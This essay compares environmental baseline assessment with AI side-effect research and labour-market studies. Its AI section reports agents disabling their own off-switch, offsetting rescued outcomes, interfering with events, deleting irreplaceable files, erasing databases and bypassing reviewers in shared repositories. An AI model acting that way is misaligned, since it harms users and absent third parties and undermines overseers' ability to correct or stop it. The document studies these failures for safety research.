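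A past baseline doesn't have to be a target. The government discusses a project that needs a strip of farmland in what used to be native prairie. The government considers the land restored when farming resumes, because expecting the prairie to come back would be unreasonable. This is fair to the company, which did not plough up the prairie. The assessor can still record that the prairie was there, so that readers don't mistake farmland for the region's original state.

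### The dispute over past damage

Some practitioners think past damage has little place in an assessment, because a decision can change only the future. Refusing the mine would not bring back the 40 units of habitat already lost. On this view, assessors should study the past where it helps them make predictions, for example if an older mine shows how caribou react to blasting, and otherwise compare possible futures.

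The US government adopted a milder version of this position. In *Guidance on the Consideration of Past Actions in Cumulative Effects Analysis*, Connaughton (2005), as chair of the Council on Environmental Quality, told federal agencies that their analysis should be "forward-looking". They should describe the present effects of past actions where this was relevant and useful to the decision, and could generally do so in aggregate, "without delving into the historical details of individual past actions".

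This would save the caribou assessor a lot of work, because they could report that 40 units were lost without finding out how many were lost to logging and how many to roads. The danger is that an agency will describe only the 60 units that remain, call this the aggregate effect of the past, and never mention the 40 that were lost.

An assessment can also focus on the future and still include the past. Noble wants assessors to concentrate on possible futures and complains that many scientific studies only measure change up to the present. But the regional assessments he proposes cover past, present and future conditions.

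#### The airport and the dams

American courts have objected when agencies left out accumulated damage. The Federal Aviation Administration approved a replacement airport for St. George, Utah, near Zion National Park. An environmental group complained that the agency had considered only the noise the new airport would add, not the total noise in the park. The court ruled for the group in *Grand Canyon Trust v. FAA* (2002), in an opinion by Judge Rogers. According to Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Issues Record of Decision Approving Construction of New St. George, Utah*, the agency approved the airport again in August 2006, after a fuller analysis.

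A dispute over dams on Alabama's Coosa River dealt with baselines in more depth. FERC, the gas pipeline regulator, also licenses hydroelectric dams, and in 2013 it gave Alabama Power a new 30-year licence for its dams on the river, some of which date back nearly a century. *D.C. Circuit Sinks FERC Hydro License* (Stanovsky, Gannett and Glick, 2018) explains that FERC had long used existing conditions and operations as its baseline. Against that baseline, renewing a licence appears to have almost no effect, because the dams are already there and will remain. An AI developer who compares a new model only with models already on the market can get a similarly reassuring result.

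The US Fish and Wildlife Service acknowledged that the dams had probably contributed to the extinction of several species, but wrote that the relicensing "cannot take into account the historic impacts of these actions". The government's lawyers added that the surviving animals had lived in degraded conditions since at least 1964, and that the new licence would improve them by guaranteeing a minimum flow in one stretch of the river.

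In *American Rivers v. FERC* (2018), the D.C. Circuit rejected these arguments and cancelled the licence, largely because the damage was still going on. The dams continue to slow the water, change its chemistry and cover the riverbed with sediment. At one dam, dissolved oxygen was below 4 milligrams per litre 57.8% of the time when the turbines were not running, and sustained levels that low can kill many aquatic species. The Fish and Wildlife Service had included such effects in the baseline but then left the baseline out when it judged whether the species would survive. It had also predicted that up to 100% of several kinds of mussel and snail could be harmed or killed in particular stretches, without explaining why this did not put any species in jeopardy.

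The ruling did not settle American law. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Rejects Continued Operation* (2018) notes that other federal appeals courts, and earlier panels of the same court, had accepted existing conditions as the baseline. Both sides have since lost official texts that supported them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking* page lists a final rule of 8 January 2026 removing the regulations the court had applied to cumulative effects, and the council has withdrawn Connaughton's memo. The part of the Coosa ruling on endangered species rests on a separate statute.

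#### Eleven caribou

In British Columbia, a company called First Coal wanted to explore for coal in the range of the Burnt Pine caribou herd, which was down to 11 animals. The West Moberly First Nations have a treaty right to hunt in the area, and the government had to consult them before issuing permits. West Moberly had banned its members from hunting caribou for 40 years to save the animals, and it wanted the consultation to consider how the herd had declined, including the effects of dams built in the 1960s and 1970s.

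First Coal objected that this was an attempt to redress "past wrongs". It relied on the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in *Rio Tinto*, which held that past wrongs do not by themselves create a duty to consult. The court said the duty requires a new decision that could cause new harm.

The Grand Council of Treaty #3, which represents the Anishinaabe Nation, replied that First Coal was confusing seeking a remedy for earlier losses with using those losses to judge how much the next one matters. The council argued that taking more land does greater harm once half of it is gone than it would have done at the start. In the mine example, 3 units are 3% of the habitat that existed in 1980 but 6% of the 50 units that would otherwise remain in year ten.

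The British Columbia Court of Appeal accepted this distinction in 2011. The permits would cause new harm, so *Rio Tinto* did not make the history irrelevant, and the Chief Justice called that history "essential to a proper understanding of the seriousness" of the harm. According to West Coast Environmental Law's *West Moberly Nation wins second round for the Caribou*, all three judges accepted past damage as context, but two thought restoring the herd went beyond the scope of a consultation about exploration permits.

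In a later case brought by the Stellat'en First Nation, the same court limited the duty to consult to new impacts. Mondaq's *BC Court of Appeal Confines Duty to Consult to Novel Impacts* notes that the judges did not discuss how to weigh history when a decision does cause new harm. The two rulings are therefore compatible. Past damage alone doesn't oblige the government to consult about a new permit, but if the permit would add to that damage, the history helps determine how serious the new harm is.

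This position seems better than treating the past only as an aid to prediction. An assessor who knows only that there are 11 caribou cannot tell whether the herd has always been small or is about to disappear. When the treaty was made, the government's negotiators also promised that the signatories would be as free to hunt and fish as if they had never signed. Judging whether the government has kept that promise requires a with-and-without comparison that starts on the date of the treaty, so today's caribou numbers alone are not enough.

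First Coal's argument about responsibility still had some merit. It did not build the dams, and using a past baseline is no reason to hold a company responsible for everything that happened before it arrived.

### Reporting two baselines

An assessor should report at least two baselines, one from a fixed past date and one forecast without the project, and say which one the decision is based on. For the mine, the assessor could write that in ten years the region would have 47 units of habitat with the mine and 50 without it, compared with 100 in 1980.

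The right baseline depends on what the government is deciding. If it is deciding how much habitat the company should restore in return for a permit, the 3 units are a fair starting point. If it is deciding whether the region can take another mine at all, it needs to compare the habitat that would be left with what a healthy herd needs. Suppose biologists think the herd needs 48 units. The region would stay above that level without the mine and fall below it with the mine, even though the mine would cause only 3 of the 53 units of loss.

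The past baseline date should be the same for every project in the region. A public authority should set it, because a project's proponent would have a reason to pick a date after most of the damage was done. The forward projection should list the other projects it assumes.

An assessment for a renewal also needs a forecast in which the activity stops. For the Coosa dams, this would mean estimating how the river would change if Alabama Power stopped operating them, even if nobody expects that to happen.

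## Setting the baseline for an AI agent's side effects

Between 2018 and 2020, AI safety researchers faced the same choice of baseline in simulated grid worlds a few squares across. Unlike anyone assessing a mine or a dam, they could compute exactly what would happen without the agent. The baselines still caused problems, partly because the choice of baseline affects what an agent does. A mining company blamed for a drought can only dispute the finding, but an agent that loses reward whenever there is a drought has a reason to stop it.

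The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. The reward has the same form as in the robot and vase example, R − λ·d(s, b), which is the task reward minus a weighted deviation from the baseline. Researchers call d an impact measure.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason for penalizing irreversible actions instead of banning them. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban would prevent it from making one however much anyone wanted it. With a penalty, a large reward for making the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small reward for taking a shortcut does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase along the way.

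### Measuring the deviation

One measure of deviation is whether the agent could still return the world to the baseline state. After breaking a single vase, it cannot. The penalty is then at its maximum, so breaking a hundred more vases does not increase it.

Krakovna and colleagues' solution was relative reachability, which takes in every state the world could be in:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

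N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x. The term reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent could get from the current state s to x. It is 0 if the agent cannot get there. Otherwise, in a world without chance, it is γᵏ, where k is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is equal to 1 or just below it. Taking the larger of the difference and 0 counts only losses, so d is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

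Suppose a room contains two vases and the agent can stand in five places. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 states, and with γ = 1 the agent can reach all of them at the start. After it breaks one vase it can reach only 10, and d = 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach only 5, and d = 0.75, so breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty too.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. For an action a in state s, the agent receives:

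R(s, a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] ÷ [Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

R(s, a) is the task reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The first sum adds up the changes across all the goals. Dividing by the second sum, called the scale in the paper, expresses that total as a proportion of what the agent could achieve by waiting.

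Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent waits and 10, 2 and 3 if it shoves a crate into a corner. The changes add up to 5, and dividing by the scale of 20 gives a deviation of 0.25. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty for the shove is about 0.17, so the agent will take a harmless detour unless the detour reduces its reward by more than that.

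The auxiliary goals do not have to describe anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in their small worlds. Their explanation is that goals overlap, so an action that ruins equipment or traps a crate hinders many of them, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify.

### Three baselines in miniature worlds

| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Closest environmental counterpart |
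|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | A before-and-after comparison |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | A with-and-without comparison |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at its latest step | Judging each permit against the world that earlier permits left behind |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt doesn't change how fast it can get there. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, on a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the ideal, because it usually left the dish alone. When the researchers added a penalty based on either relative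 reachability or attainable utility, measured against the starting state, the score fell to 0. Eating the sushi would permanently change the world from its starting state, so the agent avoided the penalty by removing the dish before the customer could eat it.

The researchers call this interference. Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) introduced a formal test for it, which sets the task reward to zero and checks whether any behaviour then scores better than the default one, such as doing nothing. If so, the penalty itself is giving the agent a reason to interfere. A before-and-after comparison of a mine makes the same mistake when it counts background change as an effect of the mine.

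Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted avoids that mistake, since the customer eats the sushi in both. But this baseline failed in another environment, where a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline and the usual form of relative reachability (γ below 1), the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. This behavior, called offsetting, occurred because the vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. A contractor charged for every difference from what was forecast to happen without them would have a similar reason to drain a marsh after being paid to restore it.

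Stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced, avoids both problems. It penalizes the agent once for lifting the vase, at the moment the agent earns the reward, and after that the baseline includes the intact vase. Their 2019 experiments showed how much the choice of baseline affected the agent's behavior. In five small worlds, an agent using the full method avoided trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. With the starting-state baseline instead, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back.

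The stepwise baseline doesn't account for delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The usual fix is to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the results.

Even this repair misses some cases. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation correctly predicts the breakage and penalizes the agent for opening the door. But the penalty applies whether or not the agent then closes the door, and the broken vase is part of the baseline from then on, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues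 therefore went back to inaction from the start, which rewards closing the door. To keep the agent from putting rescued vases back on belts, they suggested giving the task reward in every state where the task is complete, instead of once.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) identified three problems with using a reward for the finished state to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in that state. Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done also has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper concluded that offsetting was unsolved because no existing baseline allowed the agent to close the door but not to break the vase.

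These methods also had to scale beyond the early worlds, which had only dozens of states, and the exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The method used a single auxiliary goal, which the system learned. On the task with the most background change, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. On another task, it caused only about a quarter fewer side effects than the ordinary agent, and it stopped moving when λ was high enough.

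### Permits and running totals

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent's past damage counts as normal, as it does under a shifting baseline in environmental assessment. This matters less for the agent because its penalties add up over its steps. Take the ten mines that each removed 5% of the remaining caribou habitat, 24 units in all. Suppose one agent plans all ten, earns a reward of 20 when the last is finished, and loses 1 for each unit of habitat. Ignoring discounting, its penalties would total 24, more than the reward, so it does better by building nothing. A government that refuses any mine taking more than 10% of the remaining habitat would approve all ten, because a pass-or-fail test doesn't add up the losses from one mine to the next.

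Unlike the permit test, Turner and colleagues' scale can give the same habitat loss more weight when less habitat is left. If the agent's options shrink along with the habitat, a loss of 3 units counts as 5% when 60 are left and 8% when 38 are left. The Grand Council of Treaty #3 made much the same argument about land.

However, the running total sets a penalty but does not cap the agent's impact. If the ten mines earned 30, the agent would build them all. The total also covers only one agent. If ten agents each had one mine that earned 4, each would be penalized at most 3, so all ten mines would be built.

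A designer can combine the two kinds of test. *POLAR* (2026) does this for language-model agents that operate software tools. It scores each action by how far a later action could reverse or make up for it, and computes a pass-or-fail verdict and a cumulative loss for the whole sequence. A permitting system could do the same by recording how much each approval used up.

### Several agents in one environment

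With several agents, the outcome of one agent "doing nothing" depends on what the others do. Suppose an online service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and fails when 40 agents each send 30, for a total of 1,200. If one agent assumes that the other 39 will carry on, the service would fail even without its requests, because the others would send 1,170. If it assumes that they will all stop, its own 30 requests do no harm. Under either assumption, none of the 40 agents is penalized for bringing down the service.

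An agent that could see the others' current load might do better, but that information may be out of date by the time it acts. *Position* (2026), which argues for borrowing methods from database design, points out that language models take a long time to reason, and other agents keep changing the shared environment in the meantime. *CoAgent* (2026) describes the methods in use. Designers can run one agent at a time, which would make "doing nothing" well defined again but would be slower than running them in parallel. They can give each agent its own part of the environment, but only if they know beforehand what each will need to change. Or they can let each agent work on a copy and merge the copies afterwards, which still lets some conflicts through.

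*Be Considerate* (2021) takes others into account more directly by having the agent estimate how its actions will affect the welfare and options of whoever comes after it, without knowing exactly who they are or what they want. In this simplified setting, the agent finishes before the others begin, so the method doesn't solve the problem of the 40 agents acting at the same time.

Whether penalties can control the joint effect depends on who calculates them. In the mathematical model of a shared resource in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026), small penalties can prevent total collapse but cannot restore the environment. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) reports a more favorable result, deriving the smallest penalty that keeps joint harm below a chosen target. That penalty depends on a score for each agent's responsibility,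 so somebody has to trace harm across the whole group. An agent that only compares its own actions with doing nothing cannot produce that score.

The people who bear the harm may not be represented. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave language-model agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent could edit its own files but had to ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents began editing their own files as favours to each other in 58.8% of runs on the main benchmark. On tasks that contained a trap, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent team whose software relied on those files, although there was a safe way to make every such change. By default, the agents knew nothing about this harm. An impact measure would have detected it only if the things it preserved included the absent team's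 software.

### Side effects of deployed agents

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure what language-model agents do on ordinary, harmless requests. Most of them use as their baseline a world in which only the changes the user authorised were made, rather than simulating a world without the agent. This baseline is much easier to specify for an inbox than for a river.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this to office work. It sets 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of permitted changes. A program replays everything the agent did and counts any change not on the list. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series might cancel the whole series. Eleven models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs, and made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of them. Half of those runs affected someone outside the organisation. All eleven models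 are older than today's best models, whose rates may differ.

The paper's headline figure is that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. That figure includes 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous, so the agent should ask a question and any change is a violation. These tasks have no goal to fail, so runs on them automatically count as successes. On the other 156 tasks, the figure is 4.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

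Coding agents can do more damage because they can delete things. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests on four products across 500 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains junk files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords. The product mattered more than the model inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in another.

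Qu and colleagues also found that the measurement depends on how the test describes the baseline. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch. When the researchers removed that paragraph and changed nothing else, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. Real users rarely write such a paragraph. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and an agent running in the code editor Cursor that erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists similar incidents with other vendors' agents.

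Smaller excesses are more common. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases and left behind unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. For *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks in which the reported bug had already been fixed, so the correct response was to do nothing. The five models they tested proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

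Tests that use authorised changes as the baseline cannot detect cumulative harm. If ten agents each sent the maintainers of curl an accurate vulnerability report on the same day, at their users' request, every agent would pass these tests, even if the ten reports together were more than the maintainers could handle.

### Doubts about impact measures

An agent often has no natural way to do nothing. If it is driving a car round a bend, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent with this baseline would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be a safe course of action, which an expert may have to design for each task. The 2020 paper on future tasks takes the opposite view, that the baseline should represent what happens by default, good or bad, so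 that the measure excludes harm the agent did not cause.

The two sides want the baseline for different purposes. A default is right for attributing harm, while a safe alternative is better for deciding what the agent should do next. An assessment of a mine needs two baselines for the same reason. A safe alternative is easier to find for an office agent than for a car, because the agent can usually stop and ask. However, in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a rule that made three models seek confirmation cut their unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

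It is also unclear which variables to count. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Attainable utility preservation can give more weight to what people value, but the designer must then specify those values, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Using random goals removes that need, but the penalty then doesn't reflect that toxic waste is worse than oxygen. An environmental assessor who measures deer habitat when the community cares about deer hunting has the same problem.

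Impact measures can also discourage good side effects. If the plant's agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on all change would discourage the agent from using it. Turner and colleagues deliberately penalised gains as well as losses, because avoiding being switched off increases an agent's ability to achieve almost any goal. In their tests, the version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch. Penalising gains protects against this, but it may also stop the agent from doing some good.

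It is also unclear how to set λ. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 starting high and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer misses it, going directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight while the agent works, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after good ones, though some bad outcomes have to happen first.

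The hardest case is a world where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If an agent's every movement eventually changes the weather, then every action leads to a very different future from doing nothing, and the penalty cannot single out the action that causes a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues revive an earlier proposal to compare probabilities instead of single futures. If the agent's movements change which day it rains but not how likely rain is, the agent would receive no penalty. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had built such a measure.

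## Separating one source's effect from background change

Researchers can rerun a grid world without the agent, but they can't rerun a river or a labour market without the project. The best evidence of what would have happened without it usually comes from a similar place that the project didn't affect.

### Before, after and somewhere else

Suppose surveyors count 80 trout in a stretch of river before a mine opens upstream, and 60 afterwards. In a similar river with no mine, the count falls from 90 to 80 over the same years because of a drought. Ecologists combine the four numbers in a before-after-control-impact design:

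effect = (after − before at the affected site) − (after − before at the control site)

For the trout, this gives (60 − 80) − (80 − 90) = −10. The mine reduced the trout count by 10, and the drought accounts for the other 10. Economists call this formula difference-in-differences.

| Comparison | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Affected river, before and after | 60 − 80 | −20 |
| Affected river and control river, after only | 60 − 80 | −20 |
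| All four numbers | (60 − 80) − (80 − 90) | −10 |

Either of the simpler comparisons doubles the estimate. Comparing trout numbers before and after the mine opens includes the drought's effect, and comparing the rivers only after it opens includes the 10 extra trout the control river already had.

The formula is a with-and-without comparison that uses the control river to forecast how many trout the affected river would have had without the mine. The forecast is 70, which is right only if the two rivers would otherwise have changed alike. An assessor can check this assumption against several years of earlier surveys but cannot prove it. "Alike" could mean by the same number or by the same percentage. The control river lost 10 trout, which was 11% of its total. An 11% loss would have left the affected river with 71 trout, making the mine's effect −11 instead of −10. The two methods differ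 more when the sites start from very different levels.

Evidence favours the full design, which compares affected and control sites both before and after the change. *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs* compared designs used in the environmental and social sciences and found that before-and-after studies without a control did very badly. Studies that compared affected and control sites only afterwards were also more biased than the full design. Randomised studies, in which chance decides which sites get the treatment, performed well.

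Few assessors use the better designs. *Evidence of the impacts of metal mining*, a review of 585 articles on Arctic and boreal regions, found six that used the before-after-control-impact design and none that were experiments. About two thirds compared affected and control samples. In *Evidence for the effects of decommissioning man-made structures on marine ecosystems globally*, about 3% of studies used the full design, and more than a quarter made no comparison. A likely reason is that somebody has to pay for the "before" surveys while the project is still a proposal, because they can't be done after it starts.

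### When "no significant effect" means too little data

Even a good design can miss a real effect if there are too few surveys. Trout counts vary from one survey to the next for reasons unrelated to mines or droughts. Suppose the typical variation (the standard deviation) is 10 trout, and surveyors visit each river n times before the mine opens and n times after. The standard error of the estimated effect (its typical chance error) is then 2 × 10 ÷ √n.

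By convention, researchers call an effect statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen 5% of the time if there were no effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study will pass this test when the effect is real. The power to detect a true loss of 10 trout, assuming the surveys are independent, is as follows.

| Surveys of each river, before and again after | Standard error | Power |
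|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 trout | 17% |
| 16 | 5 trout | 52% |
| 32 | 3.5 trout | 81% |

With four surveys in each period, the study will miss the loss about five times out of six. Its author will write that the mine had "no significant effect", and many readers will conclude that the mine did no harm. The same data might give an estimate of −10 with a 95% confidence interval from −30 to +10, which would show readers that the mine could have done severe damage or none.

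The few small studies that find an effect exaggerate it. With a standard error of 10 trout, an estimated loss has to be about 20 or more, twice the true loss, to count as significant.

Adding control rivers would reduce the standard error by at most about 30%, because there is still only one affected river and its counts are noisy. A better remedy is to decide before monitoring starts how large a loss would matter, and then work out how many surveys it would take to detect it. If it would take 32 years of annual surveys, the assessor should measure something less variable than trout. This planning matters most where the proponent pays for the monitoring, since a proponent who needs only a finding of "no significant effect" can get one by funding too few surveys to detect a loss.

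### Bitumen in the Athabasca River

More data alone would not have settled the argument over Alberta's oil sands, where companies mine a tar-like oil called bitumen. The Athabasca River and its tributaries cut through rock that contains bitumen, so they would carry polycyclic aromatic compounds, a group of contaminants found in bitumen, even without any mines. *Characterizing baseline concentrations, proportions, and processes controlling deposition* explains that researchers have to measure this natural load before they can detect pollution. The industry was also growing quickly, with about $159.5 billion invested between 2001 and 2012.

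A monitoring programme funded by the industry found little effect on the river. Kelly and colleagues, working independently, compared snow and water near the developments with samples from farther away or upstream. They concluded in two papers, published in 2009 and 2010, that the industry was adding contaminants.

Natural erosion was an obvious alternative explanation for the water results. A river picks up more bitumen as it crosses more of the deposit, so it could be dirtier downstream of the mines for reasons unrelated to mining. A thousand extra samples would measure the difference between upstream and downstream more precisely but wouldn't show how much of that difference existed before the mines. Erosion of the riverbanks is a less convincing explanation for contaminants in snow.

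Lake sediment can supply the missing data from before mining. When the river floods a lake, it leaves a layer of sediment, and a core drilled through the layers can include some that predate the mines. *Has Alberta Oil Sands Development Altered Delivery of Polycyclic Aromatic Compounds* (Hall, Wolfe and colleagues, 2012) addresses its title question for the Peace-Athabasca Delta, 200 km north of the mines, where residents of Fort Chipewyan had reported rare health disorders and people had found deformed fish. The study of baseline concentrations examined a floodplain lake about 500 km downstream, in the Slave River Delta.

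A sediment core provides a before-and-after comparison, and a core from a nearby lake that the river doesn't flood can serve as the control. But a core from a delta lake hundreds of kilometres from the mines contains only what the river carried that far, so contaminants could build up in a small tributary beside a mine and leave little trace in the delta. This limit matters for anyone living or fishing near the mines.

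In 2012, the Canadian and Alberta governments began a new programme to assess the cumulative effects of oil sands development. Its aims for the lower Athabasca River included assessing current water quality and the distribution of contaminants (Lévesque, Roy and colleagues, 2023, *Dissolved polycyclic aromatic compounds in Canada’s Athabasca River*). Measurements that start in 2012 can detect later changes, but only the sediment can provide a baseline from before mining.

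### Young workers' jobs

Economists studying AI have better "before" data, because employers have long kept payroll records. One large study of young workers' jobs compares occupations where AI could do much of the work with less exposed occupations, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The more exposed occupations correspond to the affected river, the less exposed ones to the control, and ChatGPT's release to the opening of the mine.

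Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the US payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

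The before-after-control-impact formula gives −11 − 10 = −21 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors prefer to use a ratio, and say that employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the control group, since 89 ÷ 110 = 0.81. This is the same choice as between measuring an effect in trout and in percentages of trout. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the control group, and total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, so neither figure means that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs.

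The study also finds no comparable gap among older workers in exposed occupations, who should have suffered too if those occupations were simply declining. The gap among young workers comes from slower hiring, as those in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them.

The French evidence is similar on hiring but not on headcount. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. But total employment does not differ significantly between firms that report using AI intensively and other firms.

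Both findings can be true. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, and each year 30 leave and it hires 30. AI then leads it to hire only 24, while four of those who would have left stay because the job market is weak. Hiring has fallen by 20%, but headcount has fallen by only 2%. Contract terminations did decline in France, as in this example. The French headcount result also covers workers of all ages, which would dilute an effect on the young. A researcher who wants an early warning should therefore measure hiring.

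A Statistics Canada study published in November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Statistics Canada's earlier *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

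AI could still have an effect even if every group grew, just as the mine could still be harming one river during a drought in both. The test is whether the exposed jobs did worse than the others, and the Bank of Canada did find a difference. Unemployed people have had increasing trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones, while the rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal between the two. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015–2019.

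The Bank of Canada's measure covers people looking for work, and Statistics Canada's earlier study covers everyone with a job, so their results could differ for the same reason as the French results. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. AI could explain the weak hiring, but so could an ordinary slowdown in which firms keep their staff and stop recruiting.

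### Interest rates and other rival causes

ChatGPT came out while the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, which makes it more expensive for firms to expand. When the first version of the Stanford study appeared in August 2025, economists at Google said that interest rates explained the result (Fortune, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar exposure to interest rates. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth without this adjustment, and by 17.8 with it. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

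In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) gives interest rates a larger role. He estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment up to mid-2025. But he finds no evidence that these changes can explain the rapid fall in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI.

Education is a more serious problem. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 17.9 points fall to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

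The 8.0-point estimate has a standard error of 5.7, so the 95% interval runs from a relative loss of 19 points to a gain of 3. The interval includes both zero and the original 17.9. An analysis with this standard error reaches 80% power only for effects of about 16 points or more. Reporting that the gap "disappears" after adjustment repeats the mistake made by the reader of the four-survey trout study.

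It is also unclear whether adjusting for education is right. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment removes a false effect. But AI may be replacing knowledge people learn at university, and then the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes it less likely that education explains everything.

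Exposed and less exposed occupations were already moving differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic relative position, and they have since fallen below it. This supports attributing the later fall to AI but doesn't prove it, because the two groups had diverged before for other reasons and could do so again.

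Longer records help separate AI's effect from background change. In a Norwegian study with records going back to 2015, Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono could not attribute the changes they found to AI, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but also reports that young people are having more trouble getting AI-related jobs while employment of older workers rises.

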